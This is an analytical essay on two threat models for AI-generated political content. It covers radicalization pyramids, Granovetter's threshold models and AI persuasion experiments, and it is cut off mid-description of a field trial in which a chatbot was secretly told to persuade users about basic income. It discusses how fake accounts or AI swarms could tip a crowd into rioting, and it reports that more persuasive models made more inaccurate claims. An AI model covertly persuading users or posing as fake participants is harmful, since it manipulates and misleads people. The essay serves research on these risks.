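# Mobilizing a Fringe or Persuading a Majority: Two Threat Models for AI-Generated Content

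## What separates persuading a majority from mobilizing a fringe

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video from short written requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT also hold conversations, and people often cannot tell their writing from a person's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which participants mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o model for human writing 77 percent of the time after a five-minute conversation. Writing a persuasive article or answering a stranger's messages for an hour used to take up somebody's working time. Propagandists, extremist groups and hostile governments, like anyone else, can now have AI do this work for very little money.

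AI-generated content could do political harm in two ways. A campaign might slightly shift the views of millions of people, enough to change the result of an election or public support for a war. Or it might move a handful of people, most of whom already agree with it, to do something costly or violent. Governments and companies need to know which is more dangerous to decide what to measure and what protections to build. A survey that detects small shifts in public opinion, for example, will usually miss ten people planning an attack.

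In security, a threat model is a description of who causes a harm, by what means, through whom, and how large the harm could be. In the majority model, harm comes from small shifts in the opinions of many people, while in the fringe model it comes from moving a few highly committed people to act.

### Minds, actions, averages and tails

Persuasion changes what a person believes or prefers, while mobilization gets a person to act, often on a view they already hold. Winning over an undecided voter with a leaflet is persuasion, and getting a loyal supporter to the polls with a phone call is mobilization. The same message can do both, but usually not to the same people. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported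 the cause beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

Most persuasion research reports an average effect, the mean difference in an outcome between people who received a treatment and people who did not. If 52 percent of those who read an article agree with its claim, against 50 percent of those who did not read it, the average effect is two percentage points. An average effect gives almost no information about the tail of the distribution, here the small share of people closest to costly action. Among 10,000 readers, a two-point average would look the same whether or not three of them had started buying weapons.

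Exposure to extreme material is also concentrated among a small share of users. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the behavioral data, most of it from the United States and Western Europe. One percent of Twitter users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to posts from Russian influence accounts around the 2016 US election. On YouTube, 6.3 percent of users accounted for 79.8 percent of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. Many of these heavy viewers already held extreme views and sought out the material, so the figures are poor evidence that the videos made anyone extreme. But the fringe model requires only that the material reach people who are already committed, and on this evidence it does.

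### The two pyramids

In the fringe model, the danger of extreme opinion depends on how often it leads to action. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many researchers and police analysts described radicalization as a staircase or a series of stages, in which a progression in belief ended in violence. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko came to think that this conflated opinion with action. In *The ABC Model*, McCauley (2020) concedes that he made the same mistake in 2008, when he used a single pyramid with sympathy for a terrorist cause near the base and terrorist attacks at the top.

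McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, replaced the single pyramid of radicalization with two, one for opinion and one for action. At the base of the opinion pyramid are neutral people, who do not care about the cause. Above them are sympathizers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence for it, then justifiers, who do justify it, and at the top the few who feel a personal moral obligation to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from the inert, who do nothing for the cause, through activists, who act legally, and radicals, who act illegally, to terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians. People can skip levels in either direction, and someone near the top of one pyramid can be at the bottom of the other.

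The case for separating persuasion from mobilization rests partly on an old finding in social psychology that attitudes predict behavior poorly. McCauley and Moskalenko cite surveys in which about 45 percent of college students reported suicidal thoughts but only five percent had ever attempted suicide. They see a similar gap in terrorism. At least five percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which comes to about 50,000 adults in each country, while jihadist actors number perhaps in the hundreds. They conclude that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act.

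They also point out that action can come before belief, or without it. People join militant groups to follow a friend or lover, to gain status, to escape trouble at home, or because small favors for a group lead to larger ones. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman, whose work they review, described people who took up a radical ideology only after joining through family and friends. Some people also talk for a long time before they act. Humam al-Balawi, a doctor, praised jihad online for months and did nothing until Jordanian intelligence officers sent him to Pakistan to make contact with al-Qaeda. Militants there offered him a bomb vest, which he wrote that he would have been ashamed to refuse, and he blew himself up at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan.

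The 99 percent figure is a ratio of two rough totals, a poll estimate and a guess at the number of actors. Nobody followed 50,000 people to see what they did. The figure also doesn't make opinion irrelevant. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has one million adults in the group, 50,000 of whom justify violence, and 500 actors, half of them drawn from the justifiers. Then 0.5 percent of justifiers act, compared with about 0.026 percent of everyone else in the group, so justifiers are about nineteen times as likely to act. Extreme opinion would be a serious risk factor, even though it would be a very poor way to identify attackers.

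McCauley and Moskalenko admit that lone attackers are a difficult case, because no group drew them in and their opinions seem to have led straight to violence. Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with fake anthrax letters, seems to have acted out of sympathy for those he saw as victims. McCauley and Moskalenko reply that such people are rare and that many lone attackers resemble school shooters, with a grievance, few social ties and often depression. That is plausible, but AI-generated content may well reach isolated people first, so lone attackers deserve more weight here than in a general theory of terrorism.

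Within the opinion pyramid, too, a common opinion can change a lot while an extreme one barely changes. McCauley reports internet polls of US Muslims from January, June and October 2016. The share who saw the war on terrorism as a war against Islam fell from 47 percent to 30 and then was 32. The share who called violence against civilians often or sometimes justified was 10, 8 and 9 percent.

### Two models, two formulas

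| | Majority model | Fringe model |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | A state, party or campaign that wants a particular collective decision | A recruiter or movement, or a chatbot that encourages a user though nobody intended it to |
| Target | Many people, especially those who hold a view loosely | People who already accept the cause and stand near action |
| Route to harm | Small shifts add up in a vote or a policy | A few people attack, riot or recruit others |
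| What must be true | The shift lasts until the decision, rival messages do not cancel it, and the decision is close | The content finds people near action and tips some of them, they have the means, and nobody stops them |

For a decision with a clear winner, such as a referendum, a simple formula captures the majority model:

Majority harm = D × P(R × s > m)

Here R is reach, the number of people who see the message, and s is the average shift, the share of them who change sides. The closeness of the decision, m, is the number of people who would have to change sides to reverse it. P is the probability that at least m people do, and D is the harm if the decision is reversed. Where politicians respond gradually to polls, harm would grow more smoothly with R × s.

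The fringe model multiplies four quantities:

Fringe harm = R × f × p × h

R is again reach, f is the share of the audience already close to acting, p is the chance that the message leads one of them to act, and h is the harm that each person who acts can do.

In an example with invented numbers, a message reaches 10 million people. A one-point shift in opinion would change 100,000 people's views, while a message that leads one person in a million to act would mobilize ten people.

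Whether the 100,000 people the message persuaded can change a referendum's result depends on the margin, m. If m is 150,000 votes, just over 75,000 people have to switch sides to reverse the result, so the message is enough, provided that everyone it persuaded votes. If m is two million, just over a million have to switch, so 100,000 is too few.

The estimate of ten actors depends on assumptions that are harder to check. One in a million could mean that one person in 10,000 is close to acting, which gives 1,000 people in the audience, and that the message tips one in a hundred of them. If only one in 100,000 is close to acting, the message has to tip one in ten, which is hard to believe of a single message. The value of h also depends on what the ten people do, since smashing windows is a police matter but a killing by each of them would be a national emergency. If others follow them in a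 cascade, in which each person who joins brings others to the point of joining, h has to include the followers and may be many times larger.

The two harms can be compared by expected deaths. If each of the ten people mobilized kills two others, the toll is twenty. A persuasion campaign has the same expected toll if it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reversing a decision and the reversal would cause 2,000 deaths. People who think elections are rarely close enough for propaganda to swing them will worry more about the fringe, while those who doubt that messages turn sympathizers into killers will worry more about persuasion campaigns. Evidence on these two points should settle the disagreement.

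Reach also works differently in the two formulas. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay Ben Tappin posted in December 2025, argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are seldom tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A majority campaign therefore needs a large audience above all, while a fringe campaign needs an audience that includes enough people near action. A channel with 50,000 subscribers, one in fifty of them near action, contains 1,000 such people, as many as the audience of 10 million.

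### What generative AI makes cheaper

Josh Goldstein and colleagues showed 8,221 Americans either real covert propaganda, probably Russian or Iranian, or articles on the same topics written by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), the GPT-3 articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, and with some human editing and selection they were at least as persuasive. But producing more articles does not guarantee more readers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than making it, and reports little evidence that people widely shared the output of the AI-assisted influence operations that AI companies had investigated. Cheap text alone is therefore less help in persuading a majority than its price suggests.

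Translation widens the audience, which may matter more than volume for a small movement because its few potential recruits are scattered across countries and languages. Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2024), listed easy translation of terrorist publications among seven categories of terrorist harm from generative AI. The list also includes help with reconnaissance and weapons design, which would raise h rather than the number of actors.

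Tailoring a message to its recipient has a weaker record of persuading people than its reputation suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies find that tailoring adds around three percentage points to persuasion, while others find little or no effect.

The ability to hold conversations is probably the largest change AI brings to the fringe model. A human recruiter can talk to only so many people in a day, and a chatbot has no such limit. But the militants in Sageman's account joined through friends and relatives rather than leaflets, and whether a chatbot can take a friend's place is an open question. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, ranks chatbot radicalization as the most difficult of his seven problems, chiefly because lawmakers wrote the offenses against encouraging terrorism with human speakers in mind. His ranking is a judgment about the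 law and doesn't measure how many cases there have been.

### How each model feeds the other

A fringe is safer when many people tolerate it. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) calls for more attention to what people believe the public thinks, because that belief can encourage or discourage political violence. In the fringe formula, a campaign that makes hatred of a group seem normal could raise both f and p without calling for action. Hall has a similar worry about "social degradation", in which AI-made conspiracy theories and grievance stories set religious or racial groups against each other. He thinks the link from such content to any particular attack is too indirect for terrorism law to reach, but that generative AI may eventually have its greatest impact here.

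Violence by a fringe can also shift wider opinion, often through the response to it. McCauley and Moskalenko use the term "jujitsu politics" for attacks that provoke a state into overreacting and so win the attackers new support. After the Islamic State attacks in Paris in November 2015, French police searched homes without warrants and placed people under house arrest, mostly Muslims. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that this gave the group the grievance it wanted to spread among Europe's 20 million Muslims. Ten attackers could change more opinions this way than the message that led them to attack.

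## Granovetter's crowd and why a few people can decide the outcome

The harm that ten violent people do depends greatly on whether others join them. The best-known account of how a few participants become many is a mathematical model from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). The model covers decisions with two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, in which each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others have already joined. Police can easily arrest someone who breaks windows alone, but the risk to each rioter falls as the riot grows.

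A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must be rioting before that person joins. At that point, the person begins to think the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks. Someone who likes the idea of a riot and has little to lose from an arrest has a low threshold. A respectable citizen may have a threshold of 80 or 90 percent, and Granovetter gave people who would never join a threshold of 100 percent. He called people with a threshold of zero instigators, because they riot even when nobody else does.

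A person can have a low threshold without holding a radical opinion. Granovetter took an example from the sociologist David Matza, who had interviewed delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not think it was right to commit crimes and did not particularly want to, but none could admit this without losing status. Their thresholds for stealing a car were still low. McCauley and Moskalenko's two pyramids also separate opinion from action, and in Matza's example the two differ because of pressure from other people.

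Granovetter took people's thresholds as given and asked what a crowd with those thresholds would do. A message can therefore affect the outcome by changing people's thresholds, who turns up, or how many others people think have joined.

### From thresholds to a riot

Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below x, and let r(t) be the share rioting at step t. At the next step the rioters are exactly the people whose thresholds r(t) has reached:

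r(t+1) = F(r(t))

If 60 percent of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is the share with thresholds of 60 percent or less. The riot stops growing at an equilibrium, where the people already rioting are all the people whom a riot of that size can draw in:

F(r) = r

For some crowds, several values of r satisfy this equation. A riot that starts from nothing stops at the lowest one and does not reach the others without a push.

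Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. In what can be called the even crowd, their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. In the equation's terms, F(0) is 1 percent, F(1 percent) is 2 percent, and F(r) is greater than r until r reaches 100 percent.

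Replacing the person who has threshold 1 with someone who has threshold 2 gives what we can call the gapped crowd. The instigator still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. F(1 percent) is now 1 percent, so the riot is in equilibrium with one person. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

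Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for everybody to join. At every level of participation L below the full crowd, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less. The gapped crowd fails this condition at L = 1, because only the instigator has a threshold of 1 or less.

### Where a change falls

Several changes to the gapped crowd show how little the average threshold reveals about the outcome.

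| Crowd | Average threshold | Rioters |
|---|---|---|
| Even crowd (0, 1, 2, 3 ... 99) | 49.50 | 100 |
| Gapped crowd (0, 2, 2, 3 ... 99) | 49.51 | 1 |
| Gapped crowd, with everyone from 3 to 99 one point lower | 48.54 | 1 |
| Gapped crowd, with everyone from 3 to 99 brought down to 2 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Gapped crowd, with one person moved from 2 to 1 | 49.50 | 100 |
| Gapped crowd, plus one fake participant | 49.51 | 100 |

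Lowering 97 people's thresholds by a point each has no effect, because only one person is rioting and all 97 still have thresholds of at least 2. Bringing all 97 down to 2 has no effect either, though a pollster who could measure thresholds would report that the crowd had become far more willing to riot. Moving one person from 2 to 1 instead barely changes the average, but it restores the even spread of thresholds, and everybody riots.

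A fake participant can set off the riot without changing anyone's threshold. Suppose the instigator breaks a window and is joined by an actor or, online, by an account with nobody behind it. The two people with threshold 2 now count two rioters and join. That makes three real rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 3, and the chain continues until everyone has joined. The fake has to be convincing only until the two people with threshold 2 act. Exposing it afterwards is too late, because three real people are already rioting.

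In the model, one fake participant has the same effect as lowering every real person's threshold by one. A single fake is enough for the gapped crowd because the gap is one person wide. If the two people with threshold 2 had threshold 3, it would take two fakes. In a crowd where nobody will act until half the others have, a handful of fakes would have no effect. Granovetter allowed for people misjudging the numbers. They may overestimate the size of a riot out of wishful thinking, or underestimate support for something because those who have already acted keep quiet about it. He did not consider anyone faking participants.

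The number of fakes needed also depends on whether people count participants or judge their share of the crowd. Granovetter's crowds have 100 members, so the count and the percentage are the same. In a crowd of 10,000 people who judge by share, one fake adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, so adding one point takes about 100 fakes. An AI swarm, a set of AI-run accounts that keep separate identities and coordinate towards one goal, could supply them cheaply. Fakes can also hold a crowd back when people judge by share. If 100 fake bystanders are added to the even crowd, the lone instigator makes up half a percent of the crowd people see, and the person waiting for 1 percent doesn't join.

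The gap can also occur among less radical people. If the even crowd had no one with threshold 60 and two people with threshold 61, the riot would stop at 60 people. The person who could restart it would be fairly cautious, and a message aimed at extremists would not reach them. The threshold model therefore gives no general reason to watch only the most radical people.

### Same average, wider spread

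Real crowds don't have evenly spaced thresholds, so Granovetter also tried a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 25. He kept the average fixed and increased the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around it. The equilibrium number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Beyond that point it declined, because a very wide spread also produces many people who never join.

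When the standard deviation of the crowd's thresholds is 12, about four people riot, and when it is 13, nearly 100 do. The wider spread adds less than one instigator per hundred people, but it also adds people with thresholds just above the instigators', and together they carry the riot past the point where it used to stall. Polarization can have this effect. If a campaign makes half a crowd readier to riot and the other half less ready by the same amount, the average effect is zero but the spread widens.

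But a small shift in the average can also set off a riot. With a standard deviation of 12, lowering the average from 25 to 24 takes the same crowd from about four rioters to nearly 100. With a standard deviation of 10, the same shift leaves it at about one. A shift in the average matters a great deal only when the crowd is already close to the critical point, and the average alone doesn't show whether it is. This gives some support to the majority model. A campaign that made millions of people slightly more tolerant of violence might lower many thresholds by a little, and no riot would start until an instigator turned up.

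### One instigator is often not enough

Whether a crowd riots also depends partly on chance. Granovetter imagined a city where one percent of people have each threshold, as in the even crowd, and where crowds are random samples of 100 people. About 37 percent of those crowds contain no instigator. Another 14 percent contain one instigator and nobody with threshold 1. In over half of the crowds, then, at most one person riots, even though all the crowds come from the same city.

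The number of gatherings therefore matters. If each crowd has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one incident has a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, and a city with ten has a 35 percent chance. Granovetter suggested that this might help explain why US cities with larger Black populations had more racial disorders in the 1960s, a pattern the sociologist Seymour Spilerman had found. Someone who used cheap content to bring people together more often would cause more riots without changing anybody's opinion.

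Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, calculates how far a riot spreads from a single instigator among N people when everyone else's threshold is drawn at random, with every value equally likely. The average final share of rioters is about √(π/2N), which is an eighth of a crowd of 100 and little more than one percent of a crowd of 10,000. In a crowd of 100, the instigator ends up alone 37 percent of the time, and everybody joins one percent of the time. Granovetter's crowd, whose evenly spaced thresholds guarantee that everybody joins, would therefore rarely arise by chance.

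A cascade is less likely where more people are reluctant. Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, corrects an approximation in his earlier paper and treats populations with a permanent group of people who hardly ever join. In one such case, each participant brings in half a person on average, so the expected total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or two people including the instigator, however large the crowd. If each participant brought in 0.9 of a person, the total would be ten. To include followers, the fringe formula has to multiply h by this total, so an average of half a recruit each only doubles the harm.

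Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, start with a group of instigators instead of one. In their worked example, everyone else's thresholds form a symmetrical hump around 50 percent. If instigators make up 5 percent of a very large crowd of this kind, 6 percent of the crowd ends up rioting, and if they make up 10 percent, 17 percent does. Above one ninth, about 11 percent, everybody joins. Very close to one ninth, the outcome depends on chance differences between crowds, and about half of very large crowds stall with around a quarter rioting, while in the rest everybody joins. In a population like this, a fringe below a tenth remains a small minority, and extra recruits make little difference until it reaches the tipping share.

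### People who act out of character

Granovetter's people are perfectly reliable. Someone with threshold 25 never acts when 24 others have and always acts when 25 have. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this with a probability. If L percent of the group is active and a person's threshold is T percent, that person is active at the next step with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

The number m sets how reliably people follow their thresholds, and a larger m brings the rule closer to Granovetter's. When participation exactly equals a person's threshold, the chance that they join is one half. In the main version, where m is 0.2, a person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter in a crowd of 100 has a 45 percent chance of joining, so the gap in the gapped crowd is no longer much of an obstacle.

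Macy and Evtushenko drew groups of 100 from a population at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people always followed their thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people were slightly unreliable, every group reached full participation within about 25 steps, and groups of 1,000 took about ten steps. Groups of ten remained hard to predict. Randomness could also start a riot in a group with too few instigators, when somebody who would normally have waited acted first, which they call spontaneous instigation.

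This weakens the lesson of the gapped crowd. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that organizers of small groups should make sure the instigators come, while organizers of large groups should worry about the general level of enthusiasm and be patient. In a large group, the average is again a good guide to the outcome, as the majority model assumes.

How far this applies to violence depends on how unreliable people are. With m at 0.2, a person with threshold 25 has a 0.7 percent chance of acting at any step even if nobody else has. Among 100 such people, the chance that at least one will start is roughly even at every step. Those odds may be right for booing a speaker, but they seem high for throwing a petrol bomb, which can bring a long prison sentence. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations and did not estimate m from any real crowd. If the true chance of someone starting violence is far lower, instigators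 matter again.

### Friends and networks

In the basic model, everyone watches the whole crowd and gives each person equal weight. Granovetter relaxed this by letting a friend count as two strangers. In a crowd of 100 where 48 are rioting, a person with a threshold of 50 percent would not join under the basic model. But if the person has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are rioting, counting friends twice gives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins.

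Friends who aren't rioting also count double. If the person with threshold 1 in the even crowd has 20 such friends, one rioter makes up less than one percent of the weighted crowd that person sees, so they don't join and the riot stops there. In simulations with friendships, the even crowd most often ended with a single rioter. The gapped crowd's outcome was much more stable, and even when friendships changed it, the crowd rarely got beyond five to ten rioters. Riots that spread through a whole crowd are therefore more fragile than they appear in the basic example.

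Many people, especially online, see only what their own contacts do. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, modeled people in a sparse random network who act when a large enough fraction of their contacts has acted. Someone with a threshold of 30 percent and three contacts needs only one of them to act, but with ten contacts it takes three. Most small shocks in such a network die out, but very rarely one spreads through a large part of it. Watts found that this could happen in two regimes, one where a shortage of connections limits the spread and another where people have so many contacts that a single one rarely moves them.

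One convincing fake person therefore has more influence in a small private group than in a public square, and even more if members think it is a friend. But if the group is cut off from everyone else, its action can't spread further.

### How large a committed minority has to be

Most of the work so far is mathematics and simulation. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested critical mass on real people. The researchers paid ten online groups, each of about 20 people, to agree on a name for something. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates joined it, pushed for a different one and never gave way. Minorities that reached about 25 percent of the group abruptly overturned the established name, while smaller ones failed.

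The researchers planted the minority, so the experiment was close to a test of fake participants, and it shows that they can work. A quarter of a group of 20 is five people, and running five fake accounts in a chat group costs almost nothing. Faking a quarter of a city would be much harder. The task also differed from a riot because participants earned money for matching each other and risked nothing by switching, so they had good reason to follow whichever name seemed to be winning. People may need to see many more others act before they risk arrest or injury, though those who already want to riot may need only one or two.

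Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) report in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* that estimates of the critical mass needed to change a convention typically fall near 20 to 30 percent. In their own simulations, ordinary people copy the majority among their neighbors, while committed people move around the network and never change their minds. In many set-ups, the committed minority converted everybody given enough time, and its size mainly affected the speed. This was almost bound to happen, because nobody on the other side was committed. In politics, established opinions usually have committed defenders too.

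The confederates in the experiment were a committed minority who kept up steady pressure until others changed a habit, while Granovetter's instigator acts once and the rest of the crowd either follows or doesn't. The 25 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how many instigators a riot needs.

### Testing the model

Granovetter admitted that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and added that they depend on the situation. The same person may have a different threshold in another riot or after police reinforcements arrive, so measurements from last year's riot may not describe this year's crowd.

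Researchers can infer thresholds from the order in which people joined, so that someone who acted after 40 others is assigned a threshold of 40. Granovetter called this tautological, since any sequence of events yields a set of thresholds that fits it. The method can still be useful if the thresholds predict something new. In his 1977 dissertation, David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He worked out how women's characteristics related to their thresholds in 18 villages, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods where the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better where they explained more than half. Granovetter urged caution because some of the characteristics could not have been known in advance.

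That test concerned contraception, a decision that villagers made over ten years. Riots last hours or days, and the police seldom have a list of who joined when, so for most outbreaks people apply the model only afterwards. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, describes cascade models as one of the strongest currents in the debate over the Arab Spring and sets out problems with them. One obvious difficulty is that the model can fit any result. It can explain an uprising by saying that the thresholds lined up, and calm in a neighboring country by saying that there was a gap. Without independent evidence about the thresholds, such an explanation only restates what happened.

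There is some hope of predicting tipping points. Shymanski and colleagues point to controlled experiments by James Andreoni and colleagues in 2021, in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point. But the experimenters had a degree of control over conditions that no police force has.

People who act together may not be influencing one another. Granovetter quoted Max Weber's example of pedestrians who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. He wrote that his model is of little interest if most thresholds are at 0 or 100 percent, because people's behavior then does not depend on others. A message that reaches a million people at once can work like the rain. A hundred of them, each of whom would have gone alone, might attack the same target that night. Distinguishing this from a cascade requires evidence of what each person knew when they set out. The distinction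 matters for prevention because hiding the size of the early crowd can stop a cascade, but it won't stop people who would have gone alone.

The model also requires that people can see what others are doing and join in. A lone attacker who plans in secret has a threshold of zero and usually no followers. The threshold model labels this person an instigator but doesn't explain how someone comes to have a threshold of zero.

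## Shifting average opinion in survey experiments and in an eight-week field trial

Lowering 97 people's thresholds by a point each changed nothing in Granovetter's gapped crowd. But every vote in an election counts the same, so small shifts among many people add up. The majority formula multiplies the average shift, s, by the reach, R. Most researchers who study AI persuasion have measured s, usually by paying people to talk to a chatbot, and found large effects. Far fewer have measured how many people would have such a conversation without being paid.

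### Nine minutes with a chatbot

The largest experiments so far come from Britain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults online between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 language models. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. They used 707 statements, balanced between left and right, on subjects such as housing, immigration and defense. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

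The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two rounds and still be paid. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

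An average shift on an agreement scale does not show how many votes would change. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 still disagrees with the statement, and an average shift of ten points could come with many people crossing the middle of the scale or with very few.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, in which developers shape how a model responds after it has learned from a large body of text, mattered more. The newer of two GPT-4o versions that were probably the same size was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one.

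Hackenburg and colleagues then tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies change people's minds, and had it choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at every turn. This made open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive. A version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop went from about six points to about nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with modest resources could therefore get around the safeguards that large companies put on their own chatbots.

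Models also shifted opinion more when told to focus on facts and evidence (10.6 points on average) than when told simply to be as persuasive as possible (8.3 points). Two techniques that human campaigners value did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, a long, sympathetic exchange about personal experience. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

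Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each extra factual claim. Greater persuasion also tended to come with lower accuracy. An AI system with web search rated 81 percent of 466,769 claims as accurate, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to lead with facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

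The researchers estimated that an AI system combining the best model, instructions and training could move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. Nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in an average conversation. The false claims don't seem to be why it persuades people, since a Llama model told to make information up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model producing more than twenty claims in a few minutes starts to run out of true ones.

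### Against champion debaters

A large effect in an experiment might only show that people who are paid to listen are easy to persuade, whether by a machine or a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared AI with human persuaders under the same conditions. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner about one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age, without knowing whether the partner was a person or an AI.

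The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. To help the humans, they let the debaters choose the topics, gave them about eight hours of paid research time and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

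| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who came back for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with the AI system that had beaten them. Debaters could practice against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the studies with the public and the debaters did reliably better than the AI.

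The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 51 words and delayed them by 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across humans and machines, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion. On this evidence, AI can supply several times as many arguments as a good debater in the same time, but it isn't better at choosing them.

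The AI also raised more money for charity than the canvassers did. But all of these conversations took place in text, which suits an AI better than canvassers who usually work on doorsteps, and nobody has repeated the comparison with speech. Participants read those 294-word replies for a median of 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues say would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

Voting choices are harder to move than opinions on policy. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues studied AI persuasion of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland in a 2025 *Nature* paper. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 adults rated the presidential candidates and then talked to an AI system that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Scientific American, the conversation moved people by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month for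 many of them. That is a fraction of the shift on policy issues, but Rand described it as substantially bigger than the effect expected from video ads.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

In all of these experiments, everyone in the treatment group had the persuasive conversation because the researchers paid them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities to persuade.

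The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones, including web search and voice, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, 4,423 people in all. Half of those who took part in the experiment were registered Democrats and about a sixth were Republicans. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot for ordinary tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it and trust it.

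In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against universal basic income with people who supported it and for it with people who opposed it. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. A control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The other 632 did too, but they also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks. Participants earned four dollars for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

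The secret instruction allowed the chatbot to mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty and offered a natural opening. It could do so once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The researchers tested the wording on real conversations from the first four weeks to make sure the mentions were frequent but didn't sound forced.

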